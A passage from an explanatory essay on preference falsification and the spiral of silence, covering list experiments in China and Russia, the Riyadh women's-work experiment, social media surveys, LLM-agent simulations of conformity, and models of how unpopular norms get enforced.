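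The theory fits some of these countries better than others. Poland's opposition was largely in the open, since Solidarity had led crippling strikes the year before. The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev had also stopped using force to keep allied governments in power, which made dissent safer everywhere at once. That would have brought people onto the streets even if they had always known what their neighbours thought. Kuran's model allows for this, because a lower penalty for dissent lowers everyone's threshold. By Kuran's account, the French and Iranian revolutions also followed a loosening of repression. In Iran, the Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed civilians open trials in military courts, partly to forestall pressure from US President Jimmy Carter.

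But if a bad day, a braver neighbour or a gentler government can set off a revolution, the theory can explain almost any revolution after it happens. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* describes Kuran's version as incompletely specified and turns it into a computer simulation. With some refinements, the simulation produced rare but sweeping collapses. The mechanism can therefore work as Kuran says, though a simulation can't establish that it brought the crowds to the square in Leipzig.

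There is better evidence that such revolutions take people by surprise. In a September 1977 study, sixteen months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini was publicly predicting the monarchy's collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Kuran argues that such revolutions look inevitable later because people stop hiding their old grievances, and many exaggerate how early they turned against the regime. Historians then find far more evidence of discontent than anyone could have seen at the time.

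### Counting opinions that people hide

To find out how many people are falsifying their preferences, researchers need questions that people can safely answer truthfully. The most widely used method is the *list experiment*, which estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any respondent revealing their own.

Suppose the analyst's company has 2,000 employees and splits them at random into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements:

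- I prefer tea to coffee.
- I like working from home.
- I enjoy watching football.

In this example, a company randomly splits its staff into two groups and asks employees how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. The first group sees three statements, about tea, home working and football. The second group sees the same three and a fourth, "The company should spend less on its main product." The first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.0. Because the split was random, both groups should agree with the first three statements about equally. The extra 0.6 must come from the fourth statement, so about 60 per cent of the staff agree with it. If only 25 per cent say so when the company asks them by name, the gap between private and stated opinion is 35 percentage points.

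An employee in the second group who answers "two" does not reveal her view of the fourth statement, but answering "four" shows that she agrees with it, and answering "none" shows that she disagrees. Researchers therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them. Hiding individual answers also makes the estimate less precise. With 800 people in each group, it can easily be 9 points too high or too low, whereas an estimate from a direct question to 1,600 people would usually be off by no more than 2 or 3.

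### China

When surveys ask directly, around 90 per cent of Chinese citizens say they support the Communist Party. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, put four standard questions about the government into list experiments in an online survey. Support for the regime was 16 to 22 percentage points lower on the lists than when respondents were asked directly. The gap was largest among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. *Making the List*, a later study of political trust in China, reports that the 2019 version of Robinson and Tannenberg's work found a gap of 25 points for confidence in the central government.

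Online samples in China tend to be young, educated and urban, so generalising from them is risky. Two further online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020, reduced this problem by setting quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. In June, 94 per cent of respondents said when asked directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but estimates from the lists were between 65 and 70 per cent. Agreement that the government works for the people was 91 per cent under direct questioning and about 65 per cent using the lists. For agreement that China's system of government is best, the figures were 86 per cent and just over 50 per cent.

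Fear showed up even more clearly on the lists. Of the people who said directly that they would not protest, only 8 per cent gave fear of the consequences as the reason. On the lists, nearly 40 per cent of all respondents did. These surveys did not find that rich or urban respondents hid their views more than others, but ethnic minorities seemed to. They sounded at least as loyal as the Han majority when asked directly, but on the lists their support for Xi was about 20 points lower.

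Other evidence suggests less falsification. *In Search of Self-Censorship* compared how often people in different countries skip survey questions about their government. People in many authoritarian countries skip them no more often than people in democracies, which casts doubt on the idea that they secretly despise the governments they praise. People skip them more often in countries like China, where no one can compete for the top office in an election. But skipping is a weak measure of fear. Where everybody is expected to approve, declining to answer may look like disapproval, so a frightened person would be safer expressing approval.

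Most of the penalties that worry people in these surveys are state penalties rather than social sanctions. Kuran's model treats the two alike because either can lower R. Chinese citizens can also have reason to fear each other. *Reputational Self-Censorship* examines this social pressure on Zhihu, a question-and-answer forum where people may hold back their views because of how other users would treat them.

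### Russia, and the trouble with lists

Russian surveys gave researchers more reason to doubt the method. For *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) ran face-to-face surveys of about 1,600 Russians each, asking how many politicians on a list they supported. Half saw three names, and half saw the same three plus Vladimir Putin. In January 2015, his estimated support was 81 per cent using the lists and 86 per cent when people were asked directly. The difference was within the margin of error, so most of his popularity seemed real.

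By 2021 the gap had grown to about 20 points, and support for Putin as measured by the lists was below half. This could have meant that a majority secretly opposed him, since the poisoning and arrest of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had given Russians new reasons to be careful. But Frye and colleagues had also run the experiment with people whom Russians have no obvious reason to fear criticising, including the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as a communist.

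| Date | Person | Support when asked directly | Support on the lists | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 79–81% | 5–7 |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% | 12 |
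| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Russians can hardly have been as afraid to admit disliking Castro as disliking Putin, so the more likely explanation is what Frye and colleagues call artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount as the list gets longer. Some people may also have answered at random, which might account for part of Putin's drop. But random answers would push every estimate towards 50 per cent, so they cannot explain Grudinin's fall from 30 to 18.

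When the researchers replaced the other politicians with everyday statements, the gaps in June 2022 grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's leaves 7 points with the lists of politicians and about -2 with the everyday statements, and neither result is distinguishable from zero. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. They found no gap for Navalny, whom about a fifth of respondents supported by either method. If lists undercount support for everyone, his real support was higher than that, and some Russians were hiding it.

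Undercounting could have inflated the Chinese gaps too. The lists could also have missed some falsification, since people who believe the state watches everything they do online may not trust a list either. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Undercounting is unlikely to explain all of the Chinese results, particularly the answers about protest, where the lists showed *more* agreement with the sensitive statement than direct questions did. Undercounting would have produced less. The evidence that falsification is almost three times as common in China as in Russia is much weaker, because it relies on the Russian gap from 2015. Russia's raw gap in 2021 was about as large as China's.

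### Falsification in democracies

People in democracies rarely have to fear prison for their opinions, so if they misstate their views, social pressure is the more likely reason. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment two weeks before the 2016 US presidential election, in which Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin asked people in strongly Republican states to authorise a small donation to a group that campaigns against immigration. They promised some participants complete anonymity and told others that a researcher might contact them about their answers. Just over half of those promised anonymity agreed, compared with about a third of the others.

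Among participants who had first read that Donald Trump was certain to win their state, the gap between anonymous and identifiable donors nearly disappeared. After Trump won, it also largely disappeared among participants who had not read this, mainly because more people were willing to donate when a researcher could identify them. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), which reports the experiment, interprets this as a change in what people thought they could safely say. That interpretation is reasonable because anonymous donations did not rise, as they should have if the election had persuaded people that immigration was harmful.

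The experiment reproduces one step in the chain reaction Kuran describes. When people learn how many others agree with them, they expect fewer bad consequences from speaking and start to say different things, even though their opinions have not changed. The experiment does not reproduce the later steps, in which each new speaker encourages another. The participants were also worried about a stranger who might phone them, which is much less serious than losing a friend or a job.

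More recent evidence was gathered less carefully. In 2025, Econlib reported on confidential interviews that researchers at Northwestern University held with 1,452 students there and at the University of Michigan. Of these students, 88 per cent said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically, and more than 80 per cent said they had handed in work that misrepresented their views to match a professor's. Seventy-eight per cent said they censored themselves about gender identity, and 72 per cent about politics.

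These numbers probably overstate how much students falsify. The question about progressive views covers a student's entire time at university, so someone who pretended once counts the same as someone who pretends every day. It also covers pretence in only one direction, so it can't show whether other students hid progressive views from conservative friends or relatives. The students came from two selective universities and don't represent the whole country. Most importantly, the interviews had no comparison group. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin could compare anonymous choices with identifiable ones, while the Northwestern researchers had only the students' own accounts of what they did elsewhere. Students may have given the answers they thought the interviewers wanted, which would itself be a kind of falsification. Still, the interviews make it hard to believe that falsification is rare on these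 two campuses.

Mounk gives an example from journalism. For much of the pandemic, leading American publications dismissed the idea that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory. Then *New York* magazine ran a long article that took it seriously, and within weeks several others had followed. Mounk suggests that no journalist wanted to be the first to look like a crank. That may be right, and the timing looks like what happens when one person's threshold falls from 20 to 10. But Mounk acknowledges that evidence for the theory had also been building, so some journalists may have sincerely changed their minds, and nobody had asked them anonymously beforehand what they believed.

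### Is there a true preference to hide?

The concept of preference falsification assumes that people have a private preference that can differ from the one they state in public, an assumption that may be doubted. People form their opinions by talking to others, and they often say different things to a spouse, a priest and a pollster without feeling that they are lying to any of them. A voting booth is also a social setting, with its own expectations about how a good citizen chooses. On this view, researchers who get different answers from a list experiment and a direct question have recorded how people respond in two situations, and have no grounds for calling either answer the true one.

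Most of this does not undermine Kuran's definition. It defines a private preference as what a person would choose in a secret ballot, wherever the preference came from and however shallow or temporary it is. Kuran even gives revolutionary leaders the job of changing private preferences by persuading people that a new order would serve them better. The theory depends on people acting differently when others can hold their choice against them, and the donation experiment found that they do. This difference also matters in practice, whatever it is called. If the analyst's colleagues would vote seven to three against the budget in secret but ten to nothing for it aloud, the company's decision depends on how it holds the vote.

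The doubt is stronger where people have no settled opinion. Few Russians in 2021 can have thought much about Castro. Someone might say "yes, I suppose so" when asked about him alone and then leave him out when counting names on a list, without hiding anything. Part of the gap for Castro may come from such answers. Researchers should be slow to call a difference between two answers falsification on subjects people rarely think about.

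The 1989 model also treats private preferences as fixed while people decide what to say, although someone who conforms for long enough may come to believe what they say. If a survey shows no gap between public and private opinion, people may therefore be speaking freely, or years of caution may have changed what they believe.

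## The spiral of silence: how people judge which views are safe

In Kuran's example, each of the ten people knew how many others had already spoken out. The analyst doesn't know this number for her office. She has to guess which views are safe based on what people say at meetings, who nods along, and what happened to the last person who disagreed. Her guess may be badly wrong, and her colleagues will use what she says or doesn't say to make their own guesses.

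The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann built a theory around these guesses. According to AURA Lab's *spiral of silence*, she started from a puzzle in the 1965 West German election. The two main parties were level in voting intentions, yet voters' expectations about who would win swung sharply. She came to think that people's impression of what others thought had changed, and that this impression had effects of its own.

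### The loop

A *spiral of silence* is a loop in which people who think they are outnumbered fall silent, which makes their view look even rarer. Noelle-Neumann (1974) argued in *The Spiral of Silence* that the loop starts with fear of isolation. Citing Asch's experiments, she claimed that most people care more about avoiding isolation than about their own judgement. Her "fear of isolation" also includes doubt about one's ability to judge, so it combines the two kinds of influence that Deutsch and Gerard had tried to separate.

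Because people fear isolation, they keep estimating which views are common and which are gaining ground. Noelle-Neumann called this ability a "quasi-statistical organ". People use it to judge how many others hold a view, how strongly they hold it and how likely they seem to win, especially when they expect to have to take a position in public. People who think their side is winning talk freely, while those who think it is losing become less sure of themselves and say less. Everyone else then hears one view more often and more confidently, so they revise their estimates and the process repeats.

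She found an early description of this in Tocqueville's book on the French Revolution. Tocqueville wrote that when the French Church stopped defending itself in the eighteenth century, people who still believed were afraid of being the only ones. They joined the crowd that despised religion, which made the opinion of part of the population look like everyone's.

Kuran's thresholds depend on how many people have spoken out so far. Noelle-Neumann thought expectations matter more, so that a minority who expect to win will speak up while a majority who expect to lose go quiet. In a January 1971 survey, West Germans were about evenly divided on whether to recognise East Germany, and each side tended to think it had the majority. But 70 per cent of the supporters expected support to grow over the next year, while only 29 per cent of the opponents expected opposition to grow. West Germany signed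 a treaty with East Germany about two years later.

Noelle-Neumann argued that people depend almost entirely on the mass media for facts about anything outside their own lives and for their sense of what others think about it. If newspapers and broadcasters present one side as unanimous or likely to prevail, they can start a spiral against a view that most people hold. Anyone able to fake enough voices could do the same. She left open whether slanted coverage comes from journalists' convictions, their professional habits, or who holds the key jobs.

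### A conversation on a train

To measure willingness to speak, Noelle-Neumann asked people to imagine a long train journey on which the other passengers begin to discuss a controversial subject, and to say whether they would join in. Her institute put questions like this to representative samples of 1,000 to 2,000 West Germans, mostly in 1971 and 1972. Across four of the topics and nearly 10,000 interviews, 36 per cent said they would like to discuss the subject and 51 per cent said they would not. Men were more willing than women (45 per cent against 29), and senior managers and officials were more willing than farmers (47 per cent against 19).

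She mainly compared two groups that both believed West Germany was moving towards socialism. One group welcomed this and so saw itself as winning, while the other thought it dangerous and so saw itself as losing.

| Respondents who expected socialism | Welcomed it: would discuss it on the train | Feared it: would discuss it on the train |
|---|---|---|
| August 1972 survey | 53% | 28% |
| Interested in politics, 1972 | 67% | 43% |
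| Little or no interest in politics, 1972 | 34% | 16% |

In the August survey, 388 people feared socialism and 229 welcomed it, but a passenger listening to such conversations would have heard slightly more from those who welcomed it. This gap in willingness to talk also appears among people equally interested in politics, so a difference in interest does not explain it.

Age might explain some of the difference, since young people were more willing to talk and Noelle-Neumann did not break these results down by age. But willingness differed by only 15 points between the youngest and oldest groups, compared with 25 points between the winning and losing sides, so age is unlikely to explain all of it. A more serious problem is that people may prefer to chat with strangers about things they look forward to, and the comparison cannot separate this preference from fear of isolation.

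### People who speak regardless

On two of Noelle-Neumann's twelve topics, the minority was at least as willing to talk as the majority. These minorities were the opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw and the supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss. Each made up 17 to 25 per cent of respondents, against majorities of 53 to 61 per cent. Noelle-Neumann suggested that a long struggle can reduce a minority to a "hard core" who will neither change their minds nor keep quiet. Some of them get used to isolation, and many choose friends and newspapers that agree with them.

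The idea of a hard core is plausible, and some of Asch's students never gave in either. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, because any minority that stays loud can be called a hard core, while one that goes quiet fits the spiral. Noelle-Neumann added the idea after seeing her results. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to identify such people in advance, for instance by measuring how much an issue matters to them.

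Nekmat (2019), in *Polls Versus Commenters*, ran an experiment about gay rights with 414 undergraduates in Singapore. Students who felt more personally involved in the issue were more likely to comment, even after he controlled for whether others agreed with them. If the less committed members of a minority fall silent first, those still speaking will be unusually committed. Outsiders may then conclude that everyone who holds the view is a zealot, which would give its milder supporters another reason to keep quiet.

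### How large the effect is

Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan (1997) pooled 17 surveys and found a correlation of about 0.05 between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak. This is very small, since 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018), in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited*, combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10, which was no weaker online than offline.

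The correlation was much larger, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected their own lives. Relatives are usually more forgiving than strangers, but most people would find it hard to replace their family, while few need a stranger's goodwill. The analyst sees her colleagues every day and depends on them for her next project, so her position is more like a relative's at dinner than a passenger's on a train.

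Nekmat's experiment also suggests that people pay most attention to those who could reply to them. He varied whether the commenters in an online forum agreed with each student and whether opinion polls did. Agreement with the commenters made students more likely to post a comment, but agreement with the polls had no such effect by itself. A national poll may show that millions of people share a student's view, but they won't be in the forum to defend her.

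The results also depend on how people express themselves. In a 1986 survey of 432 residents of Madison, Wisconsin, people who shared the national majority's opinion on abortion were more willing to discuss it with a stranger, according to *Perceptions of Opinion "Climates" and Willingness to Discuss the Issue of Abortion*. This did not hold for another way of expressing an opinion.

Most of these studies could not test the loop, because a one-time survey cannot show whether people grow quieter as their side seems to lose ground. In *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence*, Matthes surveyed the same people about unemployment three times, compared changes in the apparent climate of opinion with changes in what they were willing to say, and found support for the theory.

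### What a small correlation can do

Suppose a town of 1,000 people is evenly split over a new bypass, but everyone wrongly believes that supporters outnumber opponents. If half the town speaks up overall, a correlation of 0.10 means that 55 per cent of supporters and 45 per cent of opponents speak. With a correlation of 0.34, the figures would be 67 and 33 per cent.

With the smaller correlation, 275 supporters and 225 opponents speak. The next round depends on how many of these speakers each resident hears. Suppose each resident hears a random ten. About half the residents will hear more supporters than opponents, about a quarter will hear more opponents, and the rest will hear equal numbers of each. If people act on what they have heard, about 51 per cent of supporters and 49 per cent of opponents will speak in the next round, so the mistake will have almost disappeared.

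Now suppose that all 500 speakers post on a website that everyone reads. Every resident sees that supporters are ahead, 275 to 225, so the same people keep speaking and the rest stay quiet. The town is still evenly divided, but the false majority can last indefinitely. A weak effect can therefore matter a good deal when everyone hears the same large group of people, as with national media or a popular online forum.

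However, this example has no spiral. The gap stays at ten points, and nearly half of the opponents still speak. The minority would fade away only if a large apparent lead silenced more people than a small one does, and the average correlation doesn't show whether that happens. Committed people keep speaking, which limits how far the visible minority can shrink, and an election or a referendum can reveal the true numbers. Friends who agree can also keep holding a view in private, however unpopular it looks elsewhere.

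The average could still hide strong effects. Most people in most studies may not have cared much about the topic or the audience, while a few cared a great deal about both. The correlation of 0.34 among family, friends and neighbours is some evidence for this.

### Social media

Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* (2014) tested whether social media gave unpopular views an outlet, as some people had hoped. In August and September 2013, Pew surveyed 1,801 American adults about Edward Snowden, a contractor who had revealed that the US government was collecting records of Americans' phone calls and emails. The country was divided over whether his leaks served the public interest. While 86 per cent of adults were willing to discuss the story in person, only 42 per cent of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it on those sites. Of the 14 per cent who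 would not discuss it in person, almost none (0.3 per cent) would do so on social media.

People were more willing to speak when they thought their audience agreed with them.

| Setting | Odds of being willing to join in, if others seemed to agree |
|---|---|
| At work | 2.92 times as high |
| On Facebook | 1.91 times as high |
| At a family dinner | 1.90 times as high |
| At a restaurant with friends | 1.42 times as high |

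These are odds ratios, which sound larger than the differences in probability behind them. For example, if half of the employees who expected disagreement would speak, an odds ratio of 2.92 would mean that about 74 per cent of those who expected agreement would too.

Facebook users were also less willing than other people to speak up face to face, especially if they didn't think their online friends agreed with them. Pew Research Center suggests that they may have seen others ridiculed or bullied online and become more careful everywhere. The survey can't confirm this, because Pew didn't ask respondents why they would stay silent. Some may have wanted to avoid a pointless argument. The survey also covered only one issue, government surveillance, and it was an unusual one because people might have had particular reasons for not posting about it online.

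More recently, *Supporting opinions to fit in* (Haug, Maier and colleagues, 2025) found that fear of isolation may lead members of online communities to feign agreement as well as keep quiet. The researchers presented 164 people with scenarios about immigration, a presidential election and Covid-19. They distinguished fear of isolation as a lasting personality trait from the fear that a particular situation provokes. The situational fear had more influence on what people would say. Those who felt it would stop disclosing opposing opinions (self-censorship) and would also express support for the community's opinion against their own (preference falsification).

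This study, the Pew survey and the train question all asked people what they would do in an imagined situation, and such answers are often a poor guide to behaviour. Some people may overstate their willingness to speak because the imagined situation carries no risk, or because they don't like to admit to an interviewer that they would keep quiet. Others may expect to keep quiet but then feel compelled to answer a remark. It is somewhat reassuring that Matthes and colleagues did not find that the correlation varied with how researchers measured expression. But a correlation leaves the direction of cause uncertain, since people who talk more may learn from their conversations that others agree with them.

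### Correcting the estimate in Saudi Arabia

An experiment in Riyadh avoided both problems. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, changed what randomly chosen men believed about other men's opinions on whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then watched what those chosen did. Saudi husbands commonly made the final decision on this, and in a national survey of young married men, only 4 per cent had a wife who worked outside the home.

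In October 2017, 500 married men aged 18 to 35 came to a hotel in groups of about 30. Each group came from one area, and on average each man knew 15 of the others in his group. They answered an anonymous survey on their phones, with the chairs arranged so that nobody could see a neighbour's screen. 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low, an instance of pluralistic ignorance among neighbours.

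The researchers then showed half of the men the true figure for their session. Afterward, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers reached 381 of the men by phone and questioned them again.

| Outcome | Men not told the true figure | Men told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
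| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average estimate of neighbours' support for women working outside the home | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. Some of the percentages are based on small numbers. Two wives in the first group had been to an interview, compared with eleven in the second, and the researchers had only the husbands' reports of this. The correction also either wore off or did not fully extend to people outside the room, since men who had seen figures of around 87 per cent later guessed that only 57 per cent of their neighbours would agree.

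If the correction worked by changing what men believed about each other, it should have affected mainly those who had guessed too low. Sign-ups roughly fit this pattern, rising from 21 to 34 per cent among these men and changing little, from 31 to 28 per cent, among men who had guessed too high. But the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

The figures might instead have persuaded some men that it was acceptable for women to work, which would be influence through belief. The researchers didn't ask for the men's own opinions again, so they couldn't rule this out completely. But the effect was just as large among men who had supported women working from the start and didn't need persuading. The men also don't seem to have concluded that more firms were hiring women, because the information barely changed their estimates of how many were.

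The men could also have been hiding opposition to women's work from the researchers. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national online survey of about 1,500 married men, half of whom answered through a list experiment. Support was 80 per cent in the list experiment and 82 per cent among those asked directly. Of the men who estimated other respondents' support, 92 per cent guessed too low.

A further survey of 703 men suggests how the mistake might persist. Men who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 points on average, compared with 4 points for men who discussed it very often. Silence could have caused the mistake, or men who thought that everyone disagreed with them may have avoided the subject. Noelle-Neumann's theory predicts both effects, and each could reinforce the other.

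Bursztyn and colleagues also tested the information on women. A survey company was recruiting interviewers from about 300 women who had shown interest in making calls from home. They could do that or interview people in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Before they chose, the company told some of them that 82 per cent of young married men supported women working outside the home. Of the women who were told this, 33 per cent chose the malls and 26 per cent turned up for the work, compared with 18 and 15 per cent of the others. About a fifth of the informed women who chose the malls never went, so even a real choice can overstate what people will do.

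These experiments are the best evidence that people's estimates of what others think change their behaviour, but they tested only part of the loop. They measured whether families looked for work, not whether men said what they thought. They also did not follow the next step, in which neighbours notice more women going out to work and revise their own estimates. The men's mistake was unusually large and easy to correct, so giving people accurate figures may change behaviour less elsewhere.

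### Language models that rate films

Researchers have begun to look for the spiral among AI systems. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 100 agents rate the same film one after another on a scale from 1 to 10. Each agent was a language model given the film's title, genre and plot summary. The films were too recent to appear in the models' training data. In some runs the agents also received a persona, such as a computer enthusiast who wants a faster machine. In some they received the average of all earlier ratings, and each sequence began with ten random ratings. The models included GPT-4o-mini and several small open ones, all much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

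| What each agent received | What happened to the ratings |
|---|---|
| Persona and average | They varied at first, then one side gained a small lead and came to dominate |
| Average only | They settled almost at once, on either a positive or a negative view |
| Persona only | They stayed varied, with no lasting trend |
| Neither | They were nearly uniform and positive |

Zhong and colleagues interpret the first result as a spiral, and it does look like one. The agents certainly conformed, but they had nothing to fear. They had no friends or jobs to lose, and later agents saw only an average, so they could not have identified or punished a dissenter. The average may have served as evidence about the film, much as a person might trust a high rating from earlier viewers, which Deutsch and Gerard would have called informational influence. Or the models may just tend to produce numbers close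 to any number in their instructions.

Agents with no social life can converge like this, so convergence among people does not by itself show that they are afraid. Reviewers on a shopping site, for example, may come to agree because they have learned from one another.

The agents' ratings do not show silence either, because the instructions required every agent to rate the film with a single whole number and none could decline. In Noelle-Neumann's loop, people in the minority keep their opinion but stop voicing it. Here the minority view became rarer because agents gave different numbers. To look for silence, researchers would have to get a private rating from each agent and then let it choose whether to publish one.

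Agents could stay silent in *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang and Lee, 2026), which simulated a town hall meeting about compulsory solar panels, mostly using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Before each turn, every agent recorded its opinion, how far the others seemed to share it, and how risky it would be to express it, then indicated whether it wanted to speak. Yang and Lee combined the agents' scores for unfavourable opinion and risk of isolation into a measure of pressure from 0 to 1. When this measure rose by 0.1, the odds that an agent wanted to speak fell by about three quarters.

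This imitates the spiral much more closely, but it is weak evidence that language models fear isolation. Yang and Lee took the idea of isolation risk from Noelle-Neumann's theory and required each agent to assess that risk before deciding whether to speak. An agent that has just rated the risk as high can reasonably infer that the person it is playing would keep quiet.

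## Who punishes dissent, and what punishing costs

People have reason to fear isolation only if others are willing to isolate them. The people who shunned the analyst's colleague went to some trouble and took some risk, since he might one day review their work.

Everyone who wants critics kept quiet benefits when somebody punishes a critic, but only the punisher spends the time and faces the retaliation, so each person does better to leave the punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) write that people who punish provide a public good, and that those who follow the rule without ever punishing anyone can exploit them. Punishment may begin among people who personally gain more from it than they lose, but on this reasoning it should never become very common.

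### Punishing those who do not punish

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated groups of 20 players in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). A player could break a rule to gain 3 points, which made every other player lose 1. Anyone who saw the offence could take 9 points from the offender, but lost 2 points by doing so. Strategies that scored well became more common in the next generation. Because punishing lost points, players gradually stopped doing it. Rule-breakers then gained more than they lost, and the norm tended to collapse.

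Axelrod then added a *metanorm*, a norm that people must enforce another norm. Players could now take 9 points from anyone who had seen an offence and not punished it, again losing 2 points themselves. A player who didn't punish an offence still saved 2 points but might lose 9 or more. The norm became established in all five of his runs, although he noted that it could fail if players were too unwilling to punish at the start.

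*The evolution of metanorms*, a 2009 replication, broadly supported this result, but not Axelrod's speculation that willingness to punish offenders has to be linked to willingness to punish bystanders. Running the model for longer, or slightly changing some of its parameters, can produce the opposite outcome.

Honour codes that oblige students to report classmates for cheating are explicit metanorms. Tocqueville described an unwritten metanorm, in which a writer's friends deserted him because others would shun them too if they stood by him.

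Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992) shows mathematically that punishment can make almost any behaviour stable, even one that disadvantages the individual and doesn't benefit the group. This happens when people punish both offenders and those who fail to punish them, and the penalties are large enough.

Suppose ten people in an office follow a rule that everyone must praise the product, and each loses 5 points to embarrassment by praising it. Each person also punishes anyone who breaks the rule or fails to punish a breach, which takes 2 points from the target and 1 from the punisher. Someone who stops praising the product saves 5 points but loses 18, because nine colleagues each take 2. Someone who keeps praising it but decides never to punish saves nothing as long as everybody complies. When a colleague breaks the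 rule, this person saves 1 point but may lose as many as 16 to the other eight. Nobody gains by changing course alone, whether the praise helps the company or ruins it.

In an experiment by Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, players in groups of four could keep real money or put some into a common pot. In the destructive version, each dollar in the pot paid out only 80 cents, split equally among the four, so the group did best if nobody contributed. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round without punishment. When they could punish each other, they contributed 3.4 and ended up poorer. High contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of it.

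The players may have already held the ordinary belief that contributing is generous. In a second experiment, more than half of the participants thought that others would judge it very inappropriate to contribute nothing. So the results show that punishment can preserve a usually beneficial rule in a setting where it does harm, but not that people will enforce any rule at all. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) points to a similar limit, since people punished those who took advantage of others but not those who merely differed from the majority. An enforcer who wants people to punish a dissenter may therefore have to present the dissent as a betrayal, as the analyst's colleagues would if they called her disloyal.

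### Enforcing a view one rejects

Boyd and Richerson's result explains how a bad norm survives once everyone enforces it, but not how a group that dislikes the norm comes to enforce it. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) built a simulation to study this question in *The Emperor's Dilemma*. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story in which a whole city admires an emperor's nonexistent clothes.

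The simulation had 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Five were true believers in a norm and could not be swayed. The other 995 privately opposed it, with the strength of their convictions spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. A sceptic obeyed the norm if the share of neighbours enforcing it, minus the share enforcing the opposite, exceeded the strength of his conviction. He also enforced it if that pressure exceeded his conviction by more than 0.125, a margin that represented the burden of enforcing. Centola and colleagues assumed that people who obey insincerely fear exposure, and that they pressure others so as to look sincere themselves.

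At first, nobody enforces the norm. If the five believers are scattered at random, or if every agent can see all the others, they are too few to spread it. But if three of them live side by side, a sceptic next to all three feels a pressure of 3/8, or 0.375. That is enough to make him an enforcer if his conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two thirds of the sceptics. Once two such neighbours start enforcing, agents further out also have three enforcers around them, and the norm spreads across the grid. Eventually so many agents comply that the believers can stop enforcing the norm, because people who dislike it enforce it instead.

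Adding an equal number of unshakeable opponents did not stop the norm from spreading, but replacing some ties between neighbours with ties to distant parts of the grid did make it harder for the norm to spread. A sceptic gives in only when enough of his own contacts enforce the norm, and scattered ties leave too few early enforcers around any one sceptic. The norm collapsed if false enforcers could become sincere believers, probably because believers enforce it only when they see disobedience, while false enforcers have to keep proving themselves.

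A simulation cannot show that people behave like this, and Centola and colleagues grant that a critic might call theirs as much a fairy tale as Andersen's. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested its main assumption in the laboratory. They had 52 students taste three non-alcoholic wines. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and C was the same wine with vinegar added. Each student first saw computer-generated ratings from four supposed fellow tasters, who praised A and rated B even below C. A fifth supposed taster, who answered after the student, rated A and B equally. Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 followed the majority at least in rating B below A.

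The students then graded each other's skill as tasters. Those who had gone along with the majority gave the lone dissenter worse grades than they gave the others, but only if the group would see their grades. When the grades were secret, they preferred the dissenter. If the majority had convinced them that B was inferior, they should have marked him down in secret as well.

In the second experiment, 76 students read a passage that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible, but that the researchers attributed to a Harvard philosopher. On a scale where an A is worth 4, students who graded the passage privately gave it an average of 1.56, while those who graded it publicly, after four admirers had given their grades, gave it an average of 2.73. Again, the more students had conformed, the more they favoured the admirers over a lone critic, and this effect was stronger when the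 grades were public.

Enforcing the norm also made people look more sincere. Another 45 students read about someone who had praised the same text in front of a group. They guessed that this person privately rated the text 7.73 out of 10 if he or she had also given a critic a low mark for competence, and 6.31 otherwise.

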